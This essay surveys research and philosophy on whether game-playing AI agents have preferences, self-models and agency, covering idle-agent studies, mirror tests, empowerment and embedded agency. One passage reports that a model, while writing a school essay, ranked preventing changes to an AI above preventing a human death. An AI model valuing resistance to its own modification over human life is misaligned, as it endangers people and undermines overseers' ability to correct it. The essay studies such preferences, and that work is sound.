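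In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) found more elaborate behaviour in 18 runs of six leading models of the time. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the agents had a memory store and could message an operator. GPT-5 and o3 started projects in all six of their runs, and in one run the agent designed a new algorithm based on ant colonies. Claude Opus 4.1 philosophised about its own nature in all three of its runs. Other agents ran experiments on themselves, and Grok 4 did something different each time.

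Three runs per model is a small sample. The prompt also described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and required it to choose what to explore. Szeider thinks training on human text is the most plausible explanation for the patterns.

The agents in *OpenLife* (2026) had a more open world, where they could talk to people and to each other. They mostly reacted to others, and they started so little activity on their own that the researchers reworked the system. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) avoids this problem by requiring the agent to set itself a task as a fixed step in its loop, so having a task is not evidence that the agent wanted one.

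Together, these studies suggest that what an agent does with free time depends heavily on the model, and also on the surroundings and the prompt. They offer little evidence of how an agent ranks its preferences, because an agent that draws all day has never had to give anything up to draw.

### Whether models choose consistently

Forced choices are better for this. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. By "preference" they mean a disposition to choose, with no claim that the model feels anything. They gave each option a score s such that

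P(choosing i over j) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)/400))

When two options have equal scores, the model chooses each half of the time, and when their scores differ by 600 points, it chooses the higher-scoring one 97% of the time. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite kinds of question was typically over 600 points.

The models preferred explaining concepts to recommending products or making ethical judgments. When offered a shorter and a longer version of the same task, they chose the shorter one more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. Those models' choices between questions also formed fewer cycles, in which a model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. That trend weakened when the researchers left out the six models that most strongly favoured one position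 on the page.

Wang and colleagues let the models write about anything, then constructed questions that would call for similar writing. Almost every model preferred these "leisure" questions to all the kinds that people had asked. The researchers present this as a preference that nobody trained. It is their most striking result and the hardest to interpret, because 84% of the free essays were contemplative. A model might write contemplatively when free and choose contemplative questions simply because that is the kind of text it produces most readily. The researchers had no access to the models from before they were trained as assistants, so they couldn't trace where the tendency began.

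A preference also has to hold across settings, and the evidence on this is mixed. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected over 1.2 million choices from five models for *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. They placed the same choice in different tasks, such as writing a news article, a Reddit post or a school essay. When one Llama model compared countries, changing the task significantly altered its choices in 37% of tests, while rewording the prompt did so in 10%.

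They then asked the models to choose between outcomes such as saving lives, receiving money and avoiding shutdown. The broad order of preferences hardly changed between jobs, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but the finer order did, as did the rates at which a model would trade one outcome for another. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest, so an outcome worth two of another in one job might be worth about five in a different one. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one human death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. In three of the other four jobs, it didn't do so for any region.

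The models might have been guessing what a school essay or a Reddit post should favour, as a human ghostwriter would. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate such guesses from changes in the preferences themselves. Either way, a researcher who measures a model's values in one setting can't assume that their finer details will hold in another.

Two studies of economic choices also had differing results. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) applied six standard tests of rational choice, including one for cycles, and found that models responded to what a menu offered and ignored its irrelevant features. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found that no single set of values could explain models' answers to differently constructed questions about prices. It also notes that people are inconsistent about prices, so perfect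 consistency would be too high a standard.

### An experiment to separate preference from imitation

The island runs probably reflect both human culture and a disposition of the model's own. The activities came largely from human culture, since no model would invent bowling from twelve cubes and a rock without having read about it. But Opus 4.7 took up a wide range of activities with or without the persona, which suggests a fairly stable disposition towards varied activity. Nobody has shown that it ranks one activity above another, or that it would give something up to get the one it ranks higher.

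An earlier study, *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), did add costs and rewards in coins to a virtual environment where models chose what to read, but concedes that it isn't clear what the coins meant to the models. Time on the island would be a better price, because spending it has an effect that doesn't depend on the model caring about coins. The experiment could work as follows:

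1. *Options.* Five gates lead to areas for building, drawing, climbing, testing the physics, and resting. In the resting area, no message urges the agent to continue.
2. *Equal knowledge.* Every copy starts with the same short, factual notes on all five areas and no record of past activities.
3. *Choices.* Each copy sees two gates, picks one and spends ten minutes beyond it. The researchers test all ten pairs twenty times each, switching the gates' sides at random.
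4. *Prices.* They then make the more popular gate in each pair slow to open, which uses up two, four or six of the ten minutes.
5. *Changes.* They repeat everything with reworded prompts, then with plain coloured gates whose areas the agent has to discover, and then in a world presented as a warehouse instead of an island. In a further version, some copies also get notes describing a long history of drawing.
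6. *Prediction.* Other models read only the prompts and predict the choices, as Schulz and Scheuber proposed for psychological tests.

Five options contain ten sets of three. An agent with no ranking, choosing at random between pairs, would produce a cycle (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) in a quarter of those sets, or 2.5 on average. An agent with a stable ranking should produce almost none. If an agent picks drawing over climbing 18 times out of 20 when it gets ten minutes of either, but only 10 times out of 20 when choosing drawing uses up four of those minutes, then it values six minutes of drawing about as much as ten of climbing.

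| What drives the choices | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The agent follows a side or a word, and the ranking disappears when these vary |
| Habit carried by the notes | Copies with a history of drawing keep drawing, even at a high price |
| Imitation suited to the setting | The predictors guess correctly, and the order changes between island and warehouse |
| Preference | The order and the prices stay roughly the same throughout |

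The warehouse matters because it changes the behavior expected of a character without telling the model to play a different one. Telling it to do so would be a poor test, since a human actor told to play someone lazy would also choose the resting area.

If the model's ranking stayed the same in every setting, accurate predictions of its choices wouldn't count against a preference, because friends can often predict each other's choices too. The model might then have learned its ranking by imitating people and still have a preference by this definition, just as human bowlers usually learned the game from other people.

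## Self-models in game-playing agents

An agent can rank drawing above climbing without representing itself as the one who draws, but the fourth step of the argument for agency is that an efficient player must have a *self-model*. The term covers different kinds of knowledge, and an agent may have one without the others.

| What the agent represents | Example in a game | A change that would test for it |
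|---|---|---|
| Which object it controls | The blue and orange square in ls20 is the piece it moves | Give it control of a different piece |
| What it can do | It can push a block but can't climb over one | Disable a button |
| What it will choose and what it doesn't know | It expects to get lost on a level with hidden areas | Let it pay for a hint |
| That it is the same individual over time | It writes notes now to help itself later | Swap its notes with another player's |

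People seem to acquire the parts of a self-model separately. *Scaffolded acquisition of a robot self–world distinction in a layered architecture model* places a basic sense of acting and of having a body in the first three months of life. Children begin to tell past from future by about age two, but may not be able to imagine themselves at other times until four or later.

### Finding oneself among look-alikes

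Suppose a board has four identical pieces. The player controls one of them, and whenever it moves, each of the other three moves a tile in a random direction. If the player presses "up", it can rule out every piece that went another way. Each decoy has a 1 in 4 chance of going up anyway, so after n moves the expected number of false candidates is

3 × (1/4)^n

| Moves | Expected false candidates | Chance that only the right piece is left |
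|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 42% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 82% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 95% |

A player that doesn't know what the buttons do learns nothing from its first press about which piece it controls. Its best second move is to press the same button again, because its own piece must then repeat its first move, while each of the three decoys has only a one-in-four chance of doing so. On average, this leaves 0.75 decoys that could still be the player's piece, whereas pressing a different button would leave 2.25. An efficient player therefore needs just one more move than it would if it knew the controls.

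In *Self-orienting in human and machine learning* (2023), De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues define a minimal self as a representation of one's body at a particular time and place, tagged as the one that is acting. They tested people and machines on simple video games in which players had to work out which of several candidates they were in order to play well. The 124 people played nearly optimally, but well-known deep reinforcement-learning algorithms, which had mastered much more complex games, were far from optimal.

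A likely reason is that an ordinary Atari game always draws the player's character the same way. A network can learn to track the character by its appearance, without comparing its own recent actions with what moved on the screen. This doesn't work when several objects that could be the player's character look identical.

Those algorithms belong to an earlier generation, so their failure is weak evidence about current language models. A model that beats the median person at ls20 must be able to find the square it controls, but that is easy when only one piece moves. The task can be harder in three-dimensional games. Paul, in *The computational self*, calls the general task "the avatar problem", in which a player who sees the world through its character's eyes has to connect that view with outside pictures of itself.

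*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that can process images, each controlling a body in a simulated room. The model could see its body only in a mirror, and had to go to the cube that matched the body's colour. In one version of the test, up to six other agents shared the room and some could be the same colour, so the model had to find the reflection that moved when it did.

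Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right cube in 71% of these episodes, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen 3.6 Plus each did so in 67%. Gemma4 26B did so in only 19%, although it saw the mirror in 95% of episodes. Sonnet's result is less impressive because it also chose the right cube 52% of the time in a room with no mirror. The percentages imply about 21 episodes per test, so the difference between 67% and 52% could easily be due to chance. Qwen's result is the most convincing, since it chose the right cube only 14% of the time without the mirror.

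However, a model that mistook a same-coloured neighbour for itself would still have gone to the right cube. A stricter test would use identical bodies and give the prize only for moving the right one. The strongest models of late 2026 would also be more interesting to test than these eight.

### What an agent's actions can change

AI researchers were working on a simpler version of this problem a decade earlier. *Contingency awareness* is the recognition that some parts of what happens next depend on one's own action while others don't. Bellemare, Veness and Bowling (2012), in *Investigating Contingency Awareness Using Atari 2600 Games*, turned this into a definition about pixels. After a history h, the *contingent regions* of the screen are

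C(h) = all positions (x, y) whose next colour differs between some two actions a and a′

They could calculate this exactly because an Atari emulator can return to a saved moment and try each action in turn. In ls20, the tiles next to the square would belong to C(h) because "up" and "left" move the square to different places. The yellow bar wouldn't, because it shrinks by the same amount whichever way the square moves.

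Bellemare and colleagues trained a program to predict these regions, used it to estimate where the player's character was, and gave that location to simple learning agents. They tested the method on 46 games they hadn't used to develop it. One type of agent did significantly better in 17 games and worse in 7, and another did better in 22 and worse in 6. The method rarely helped in side-scrolling games, where most of the screen responds to the player's movement.

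A contingent region can include things a person wouldn't call "me", such as the player's bullets. In the game *Asterix* it also included the icons for remaining lives, which interfered with the program that tracked the character. Some ARC-AGI-3 games don't have a character. In ft09 the player clicks on tiles to recolour them. In lp85 a participant in the think-aloud study *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) found that moving a yellow object disturbed an orange one. A player of such games needs to know what its actions do, but no single piece represents it.

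In *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2018) located the character without using saved moments. Their network predicts from two consecutive screens which action the agent took between them. In *Freeway*, where a chicken crosses a road, the cars move regardless of what the agent does, so the network can predict the action correctly only by attending to the chicken. The character's location then helps define the state, and the agent gets a bonus of 1/√N for reaching a state it has visited N times.

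Tracking its own character greatly improved an agent's score in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with very few rewards. A standard agent scored 13 points after 100 million steps of training, and one with a bonus based on the look of the whole screen scored 412. The agent that tracked its character scored 6,635, about the same as a version that got extra information from the game's memory. In *Private Eye*, however, that extra information raised the score from 5,316 to 24,296, so the learned location must have left out a lot that mattered there.

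Knowing what one controls is still different from knowing how much one can do with it. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would say yes without having a bottle to open, because it is good to have options. *Empowerment* measures those options as the largest amount of information that an agent's next n actions can carry to what it later observes:

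Eₙ(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Oₙ | s)

Here, s is the current state, A₁ to Aₙ are the actions, and Oₙ is the observation that follows them. I is mutual information, the number of bits the observation reveals about the actions. The maximum is over every way of choosing the actions, including at random.

In a game without chance, empowerment is log₂ of the number of different screens the agent can reach in exactly n moves. On open floor, a square controlled by four direction buttons can reach four places in one move, which is 2 bits, and nine places in two moves, which is about 3.2 bits. In a corner, it can go two ways or bump into a wall and stay put, so its one-move empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If it is completely walled in, its empowerment is zero.

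The noisy television also adds nothing to empowerment, because the agent's action can't be inferred from the picture. Empowerment therefore avoids the problem that the curious agents had. But Salge and colleagues describe it as a way to identify good states to be in, not as a drive to explore. They note that an agent maximising empowerment would avoid death, because a dead agent has no influence on anything it can perceive.

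An agent's empowerment is a fact about its situation that the agent may not know. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) estimates a related quantity from written records of what agents did, so the agents don't have to estimate anything themselves. Salge and colleagues distinguish an agent's actual empowerment from its own estimate, which depends on how good its world model is. The gap between the two is a useful measure of how well an agent knows its own abilities. For example, Agent 12 on the MIT island had dismissed jumping, so it had more options than it believed.

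Current models also make mistakes about the effects of their own movements. *Learn from Move* (2026) tests agents on tasks such as dragging to rotate an object. Sol, Astra, Opus and Kimi could hold the press, watch the rotation and adjust, which is the sensible way to learn an unfamiliar control. But they sometimes released before seeing what a drag had done, and Astra sometimes kept moving after reaching the right alignment. These agents failed to use feedback at the right time, a problem that turn-based puzzle scores wouldn't reveal because the game waits after every move.

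### Knowing what one doesn't know

In the room without a mirror, a model could not see the colour of its body. It eventually had to choose a cube, but it could report its own colour as unknown. Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead named a colour in every episode, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95% of episodes, and GPT 5.1 in 38%.

The theory-testing agent that Colas and colleagues built does better at this, although it never refers to itself. When its theories of the game predict different outcomes for a collision, the difference represents a gap in the agent's knowledge and affects what it does next. If an experimenter secretly deleted all the theories on one side, the agent would lose its reason to investigate. Sonnet's statements about its colour sound much more like self-knowledge, but they weren't based on any knowledge of itself.

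An agent's ability to predict its own choices is harder to test, because a good prediction may come from general knowledge. A model that predicts it will explore before committing to a plan could be describing what language models usually do. A second model, given the same game and the same record of past play, can serve as a control. If the player predicts its own next moves no better than the second model does, its predictions aren't evidence of a self-model. Its predictions would be better evidence if it could also use them, for example by paying for a hint only on levels where it would otherwise fail.

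### Whether general competence requires a self-model

The strongest reason to doubt that an agent must model itself to find the piece it controls is AIXI, the ideal agent under Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. In ls20, AIXI would soon have all the information needed to find its piece. But none of the programs it considers as explanations of what it sees contains AIXI, because they are all computable and AIXI is not. The agent with the highest possible score on a measure of general intelligence therefore does not represent itself as part of the world.

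That works because the measure places every agent outside its environment. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, starts from this point and contrasts Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to affect. Alexei is bigger than his game and could in principle hold all of it in his head. He acts on it through a fixed set of buttons, and nothing in it can damage his brain. Emmy is smaller than her world, so she can't model all of it in detail. She is also made of the same material as everything else in it, and her world can change how she thinks.

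AIXI treats itself as separate from its environment, like Alexei, even when it is part of that environment, like Emmy. Suppose a computer running a rough version of AIXI could drop an anvil on itself. Every program it considers returns another observation after every action, so it has no hypothesis in which the anvil stops its thinking. It might learn to avoid small knocks that lower its reward, but it couldn't represent what they were damaging.

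Self-reference causes another problem. If Emmy's model of the world includes Emmy, it has to predict what she will do, and she could look up the prediction and do the opposite. *Reflective oracles*, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proposed in 2015, avoid this problem by sometimes answering at random. Suppose an agent asks the oracle whether the agent is more likely than not to press left, then presses right if the answer is yes and left if it is no. The oracle can consistently answer yes half of the time, because the agent then presses left exactly half of the time, and the rules permit either answer when the probability is exactly one half. With such an oracle, an agent like AIXI can reason about environments that contain agents as powerful as itself, but no ordinary program can compute the oracle's answers.

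A 2023 variant of AIXI called Self-AIXI learns to predict its own future actions and uses those predictions in place of a full search through possible plans. Its performance provably approaches AIXI's. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) goes further by having an agent predict its actions and observations together, as parts of one universe. Such an agent can use what it learns about itself to predict others that run similar programs, which makes new forms of cooperation possible. Both theories advance self-prediction, but they remain idealised and don't show how an agent could protect the computer it runs on.

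Game designers can also make it useful for an agent to predict its own behaviour. Alexander and Pedersen describe a game whose characters have to pretend that they can't see certain players. The training environment simulates the character to find out what it would have done if the player had been invisible, and penalises it for doing anything else. A guard may accept the penalty to save a treasure, but to weigh that choice it has to know what it would have done, because the penalty depends on its own disposition.

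ls20 has no such rule, and a player can treat itself as Alexei with little risk. The harness is less forgiving. A model that knew its harness would drop the oldest messages could write the controls down in time. So general competence doesn't seem to require a self-model when the environment leaves the agent alone, but an agent will need one where its own memory, body or predictable behaviour affects the outcome. Engineers can also simply build one in, as *Towards Conscious RL Agents By Construction* does with a planning agent called SubjectZero. That establishes that a game player can have an explicit self-model, though not that it needs one.

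### Telling a self-model from talk about a self

Agent 9 on the island spelled its name in cubes. The name came from the system prompt, so the cubes are mainly evidence that the agent could read the prompt and lay out letters.

An agent's notes about its own limits can be more informative. Agent 7's mistaken note about stacking blocks changed how it built its towers. But an agent might follow such a note as it would any other advice. To test whether it treats the note as a fact about itself, the researchers could tell the agent that the same note came from an agent with a different body. If the agent has a model of its own abilities, it should then give the note less weight.

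A model can also state a fact about itself correctly without acting on it. In another of the mirror tests, Ziliotto and colleagues told each model something false about its colour. Gemini 2.5 Flash stated its true colour at some point in 95% of episodes but went to the matching cube in only 33%, so anyone who read only its statements would greatly overestimate how well it could use that knowledge. Sonnet's success fell from 91% to 14%, although it saw the mirror every time.

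The best evidence of a working self-model in language models comes from their internal activity. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed the same text in a conversation as the model's own message, a user's message or a system message. In 13 of 25 models with downloadable weights, the internal activity for the model's own message differed from that for the other two. The researchers call this difference a *self-index*. Seven of the 13 could also identify their own messages, and no model could do so without a self-index. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, gave the answer "you" a probability of 0.77 for its own messages and at most 0.07 for the others.

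Li and colleagues then edited the mark in six of the seven models that recognised their own messages. At each layer, they set activity along the few directions that carried the mark to the values it would have had for a user's message. The models stopped identifying their own messages as theirs, but answered arithmetic questions almost as well as before. The reverse edit made models identify the user's messages as their own more often, though in some cases only slightly.

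The edits also changed how models played a game that included no questions about who wrote anything. In one message, the writer claimed to have chosen a secret number. If the model had written the message, it should invite the other player to guess, and if the user had written it, the model should guess. In each model that could play well enough to test, which not all could, at least one of the two edits pushed the model towards the wrong role, as the researchers had predicted. So the model uses the mark to work out its role in the game as well as to produce sentences about a self.

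Twelve of the 25 models had neither the mark nor the ability to recognise their own messages. A model's level on these tests was unrelated to its score on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. That fits the lesson of AIXI, at least for competence at answering questions.

The self that these models recognise is also very limited. The marked text only had to be in the place reserved for the model's messages, even if the model hadn't written it. If researchers replaced one model with another halfway through a game, the second would probably take the first one's moves for its own. The island agents kept even less from hour to hour and had only their folders to go by. If agents 9 and 12 had swapped folders overnight, agent 9 would probably have taken itself to be the one who draws.

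## Standards of agency and which system could meet them

Suppose an efficient player of unfamiliar games has a world model, a goal, preferences and a self-model, if only in thin forms. The last step in the argument for agency is the claim that a system in which these four work together has the rudiments of agency. Calling the player an "agent" doesn't help settle whether that claim is true. Wong (2025) complains that writers give ethical and practical reasons for treating artificial systems as agents without asking whether artificial agency is possible.

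"Rudiments" of agency could mean a low degree of agency, some but not all of its components, or an early stage in its development.

These readings make very different claims about a player of ls20. If it has a low degree of agency, it already has agency. If it has only some of the parts that agency requires, it has no agency, just as a chassis on wheels can't drive. The comparison with a seedling is a prediction about later development, but a seedling grows into a tree by itself, while a game-playing model gets a more capable successor only if a company trains one.

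### Whether an agent needs something at stake

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets the most demanding standard for minimal agency. An agent must produce and maintain itself as an individual, so that its boundary does not depend on anyone else's decision. It must also be an active source of its interactions with its surroundings and regulate them by norms that come from its own organisation.

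Their examples show why they require all of these conditions. A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of the tremor, but the tremor serves no norm. A kitten benefits by its own standards when its mother warms it, but the mother does the work. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets every condition. Its metabolism continually rebuilds the bacterium, including its membrane, which makes sugar good for it and poison bad, and it changes how it swims accordingly. Unlike a planet, which can't fail to follow the law of gravity, the bacterium can fail to do this, and it then falls apart.

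By this standard, a system that only optimises a function fixed from outside is not an agent. That seems to exclude players of ls20, because the game's designer sets the win condition. When the yellow bar runs out, the level restarts and the player is unharmed.

Deleting the model whenever it lost a game wouldn't be enough to meet the definition, because the designer would have imposed the norm. The definition also describes an agent as a network of processes, each of which depends on others in the network and would run down without them. A model's weights stay intact on a disk even when nothing is running.

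Barandiaran and colleagues do not require an agent to be alive, and they suggest that a network of habits might sustain itself much as a living thing does. Agent 12 on the MIT island came surprisingly close, because its list of past drawings prompted it to draw and each drawing made the list longer. But the list would have stayed in the folder if agent 12 had stopped drawing, so the agent did not have to keep drawing to preserve the habit. Notes that faded unless the agent used them would fit the definition better, although an engineer would still have to build in the fading.

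*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies the same standard to language models. It concludes that a model fails the conditions on individuality and norms, but only partly fails the one on being a source of action, because a model in a harness can influence its own later inputs. One of the paper's arguments, that a model never realises its mistakes unless somebody prompts it to, is now outdated. Astra could hardly have won in so few moves without noticing some wrong guesses by itself. The paper's main objection still stands, though, because noticing that a guess about winning was wrong doesn't give the model a stake in winning.

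Barandiaran and colleagues offer a reason why agency should require a stake or a self-made boundary. If a system is an individual only because an observer treats it as one, something has to make the observer an individual too, and appealing to another observer each time would never end. This is a good argument that some individuals must mark themselves off from their surroundings, but it doesn't obviously follow that every agent must.

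### Whether an agent needs the right history

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets a standard that artificial systems can meet much more easily. An agent must have come to produce its outputs through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to their later effects.

Butlin contrasts AlexNet, an image classifier, with an agent that learns Atari games from the score. In training, AlexNet receives a picture, guesses its category and then gets the right answer. The guess has no effect on which picture comes next, so AlexNet can't learn to give an answer for the sake of what follows. The Atari agent's moves change what it sees next, and its learning rule passes credit for a reward back along the moves that led to it. The rule, called Q-learning, corrects the agent's estimate Q of a move's value in the direction of

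R + γQ(best next move) − Q(this move)

where R is the reward just received and γ discounts later rewards.

Suppose finishing the five-tile game earns a reward of 1, nothing else earns a reward, and γ is 0.9. An agent repeats the winning route of six presses and applies the full correction each time. After the first win, only the last press has any value. After the second, the press before it is worth 0.9. After the fifth, the press that moves the square onto the white tile is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, although that press has never earned a reward itself. For Butlin, this sensitivity to *instrumental value* separates a system that has a goal from one that has only a function, such as a heart.

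Butlin (2023) says in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that systems which use a model to search ahead have a form of agency that we may reasonably call acting for reasons.

On this account, learning to predict text doesn't make a language model an agent, because its predictions in training don't change the text that comes next. Reinforcement learning can make it one if it rewards whole sequences of actions. Sripada's *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* also treats such algorithms as the basis for agency in artificial systems.

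Butlin's account makes agency depend heavily on a system's past, which is awkward. Somebody could record what a reinforcement learner does in every situation and train a second network to copy it from those examples. Butlin denies that the copy is an agent, even if it makes all the same moves. But if the two networks had identical weights, no test of their behaviour or internal activity could tell them apart, and a researcher would have to check the training records to find out which was the agent. Butlin also accepts that an exact replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent.

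### Degrees, stages and low thresholds

Dung (2024), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, replaces the single threshold with five dimensions:

- *Goal-directedness* is seeking or maintaining some state in many different situations.
- *Autonomy* is acting without somebody starting the activity and, at higher levels, relying more on learning than on built-in knowledge.
- *Efficacy* is affecting the world without a human in between.
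- *Planning* is a learned sensitivity to what will be useful later.
- *Intentionality* is acting for reasons, which for Dung involves having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons and revise or endorse them.

Goal-directedness comes first, because the other dimensions have no purpose without it. Apart from that, a system can be high on one dimension and low on another. Dung says one system has more agency than another overall only if it is at least equal on every dimension and higher on some. A bacterium and Twin therefore can't be ranked, because the bacterium starts its own activity and changes the physical world, while Twin plans far better but only inside a game. So anyone who says a game learner has a low degree of agency has to say on which dimension.

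Dung and Butlin disagree about what counts as acting for a reason. Twin searches a learned copy of the game for a way to reach a winning screen, which seems to meet Butlin's standard. Dung considers that kind of search an advanced form of goal-directedness but also requires reflection. Twin's harness makes it question its beliefs about the rules, but nothing makes it question whether winning is worth pursuing.

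*The Evolution of Agency* (2022), by the psychologist Michael Tomasello, describes stages of agency from lizards to humans. Lizards pursue goals and adjust to results. Mammals such as squirrels can also compare plans before acting, great apes can monitor their own decisions, and humans regulate themselves by norms they share with others.

Twin compares routes before it moves, so it resembles a squirrel more than a lizard. But the animals on this scale inherited the earlier abilities along with the later ones, and they have bodies to feed. A language model can discuss shared norms fluently and still walk to the wrong cube in front of a mirror. An artificial system's resemblance to a late stage is therefore poor evidence that it has gone through the earlier ones or is on its way to the next.

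Luciano Floridi's *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023) sets a much lower standard. Floridi thinks AI has separated successful action from intelligence. Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, a summary of one of his lectures, describes systems that solve problems and shape outcomes without understanding, intention or genuine reasoning. Floridi and J. W. Sanders had earlier proposed three criteria for an agent: it and its surroundings affect each other (interactivity), it can change its state without an outside trigger (autonomy), and experience can change its rules for responding (adaptivity).

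Barandiaran and Almendros find this too liberal because it gives too little weight to the difference between an action and an event. Reaching for a bicycle is an action, but when the wind pushes someone into a bicycle, that person hasn't done anything. *From AI to Octopi and Back* adds that an octopus's tentacles meet all three criteria and still aren't agents.

If Floridi is right, the last step of the argument is easy to defend but hardly worth making. A system could count as an agent without preferences or a self-model, so having all four components would not strengthen the case that it is one.

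### Whether the answer depends on a frame of reference

These disagreements might have no single correct resolution. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether a system has agency always depends on choices the observer must make. They start from a version of the 2009 definition, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to reach it. They call the observer's four choices, one for each condition, a *reference frame*.

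An agent's boundary can depend on the activity. In Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, we can count the stick as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Which system is the source of an action depends on which causes we include in the analysis. Goals are even less constrained. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could have that as its goal, and any behaviour is optimal if every outcome is worth zero. A fixed policy adapts if any change in its output counts as adapting, but not if the policy itself has to change.

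Agency can depend on a frame and still be a matter of fact relative to that frame, just as a train can be travelling at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Abel and colleagues call the choices of frame arbitrary, yet they also suggest choosing frames by how well they predict and explain. Some frames do this much better than others. In the door game, the agent's moves were soon better explained by seeking the door than by fixed directions. The paper is a philosophical argument and contains no formal definition of a frame and no proof.

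Their version of the definition also drops Barandiaran and colleagues' requirement that the agent create its own boundary. A bacterium meets this requirement by building its membrane, which it does whether or not anyone is watching. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, still defends this view and traces such self-maintenance from protocells to human autonomy. But the original definition also depends partly on an observer, since Barandiaran and colleagues (2009) concede that it is often up to the modeller whether a change counts as the agent regulating an interaction or as part of the interaction.

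### Five cases

The table applies each standard to five cases. The search program is Rudakov and colleagues' graph explorer, and the trained network is AdA, which adapts to new tasks through its memory. The language-model agent plays through a harness and saves notes. Many of the verdicts are extrapolations, because the philosophers discussed only some of these cases.

| Standard | Thermostat | Bacterium | Search program | Trained network | Language-model agent |
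|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintains itself by its own norms | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Learned what pays off later | No | No, if it inherited its behaviour | Doubtful: it learns a map, but not what wins | Yes | Probably, through reinforcement learning |
| Five dimensions | At most a trace of goal-directedness | Minimal goals, autonomy and efficacy | Some autonomy and a simple goal | Goals, autonomy and planning, but only in a virtual world | Good at planning; autonomy depends on the harness |
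| Evolutionary stages | Below the scale | Below the scale | Hard to place | Resembles a goal-directed animal | Resembles a planning animal in some ways |
| Interactive, autonomous and adaptive | No: its rule never changes | Yes | Yes, if its map counts as part of its rules | Yes | Yes |
| Relative to a frame | Yes, if keeping a room at 20 degrees counts as a goal | Yes, in most useful frames | Yes for trying new actions, no for winning | Yes, if changes in memory count as adapting | Depends on whether the harness is part of it |

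The bacterium and the trained network get opposite verdicts in the first two rows. Further experiments on AdA wouldn't change that, because people who agree on everything it does could still disagree about whether agency requires a metabolism or a history of learning.

### A table that plays every game

One possible counterexample to the last step is a vast lookup table that lists every possible sequence of screens and moves in a game like those in ARC-AGI-3, with a good next move for each. A simple program finds the current sequence and plays the listed move. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a similar machine, which stored sensible replies for every conversation up to a certain length, and used it to argue that intelligence can't consist in behaviour alone.

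The table seems to have no agency at all, though it arguably has all four components by the thin definitions. Somebody could work out the effects of actions from its entries. Its moves lead to winning in one new layout after another, its choices can reflect a consistent ranking of outcomes, and it always steers the right piece.

Nobody could build such a machine. A frame has 4,096 cells in 16 colours, so there are 16⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible opening frames, or about 10⁴⁹³², while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real system that wins unseen games has to find regularities and reuse them, so good play is decent evidence of something more interesting inside. But this doesn't justify the last step in principle, because an impossible machine can still show that a definition leaves something out.

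Butlin could reply that the table has the wrong history to be an agent, because somebody had to work out all those moves and the agency was in working them out. A follower of Dennett could instead accept that the table is an agent, since treating it as one predicts its moves extremely well.

Other replies depend on what happens inside the system. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) identifies agency with the ability to model what would happen if one acted differently. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, require that actions be grounded in beliefs and desires, make sense given a world model, and have causes an observer can trace. The table fails the first test because it doesn't model the outcomes of moves it doesn't make. It probably fails the second too, because its moves come from stored entries rather than from anything like a belief.

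The best defence of the last step may be its own wording, which requires the four components to *work together*. Every plan that Twin makes with the left button depends on one rule in its code. If a researcher reversed that rule, Twin would go wrong wherever the square had to go left, and it could repair all those plans by correcting the rule. The lookup table contains no rule about the left button, so changing an entry alters only one move after one exact history.

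The last step holds if "working together" means that a change to one component alters what the others do. That is a harder test than showing that each component is present. Twin passes parts of it because engineers connected its model to its planner. Gemini 2.5 Flash's mistakes in the mirror tests suggest that the connections are patchier in ordinary language models. *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025) argues that language model agents have built-in "pathologies of agency" and are not agents in the normal sense. The models of early 2025 were much weaker than later ones, but the later ones would still have to pass this test.

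### A bacterium that plays none

The bacterium is a problem for the opposite reason. It can't learn ls20 and seems to have very little of the four components, yet Barandiaran and colleagues take it as a clear case of an agent. They do so even though they point out that it has no access to its own movement through space. It can detect only a single quantity, the concentration of a chemical, which rises or falls as it swims.

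This doesn't strictly refute the last step, which says that the four components are enough for the rudiments of agency, not that agency requires them. Butlin's account also suggests the reply that a bacterium that inherited all its behaviour isn't an agent, because it has learned nothing.

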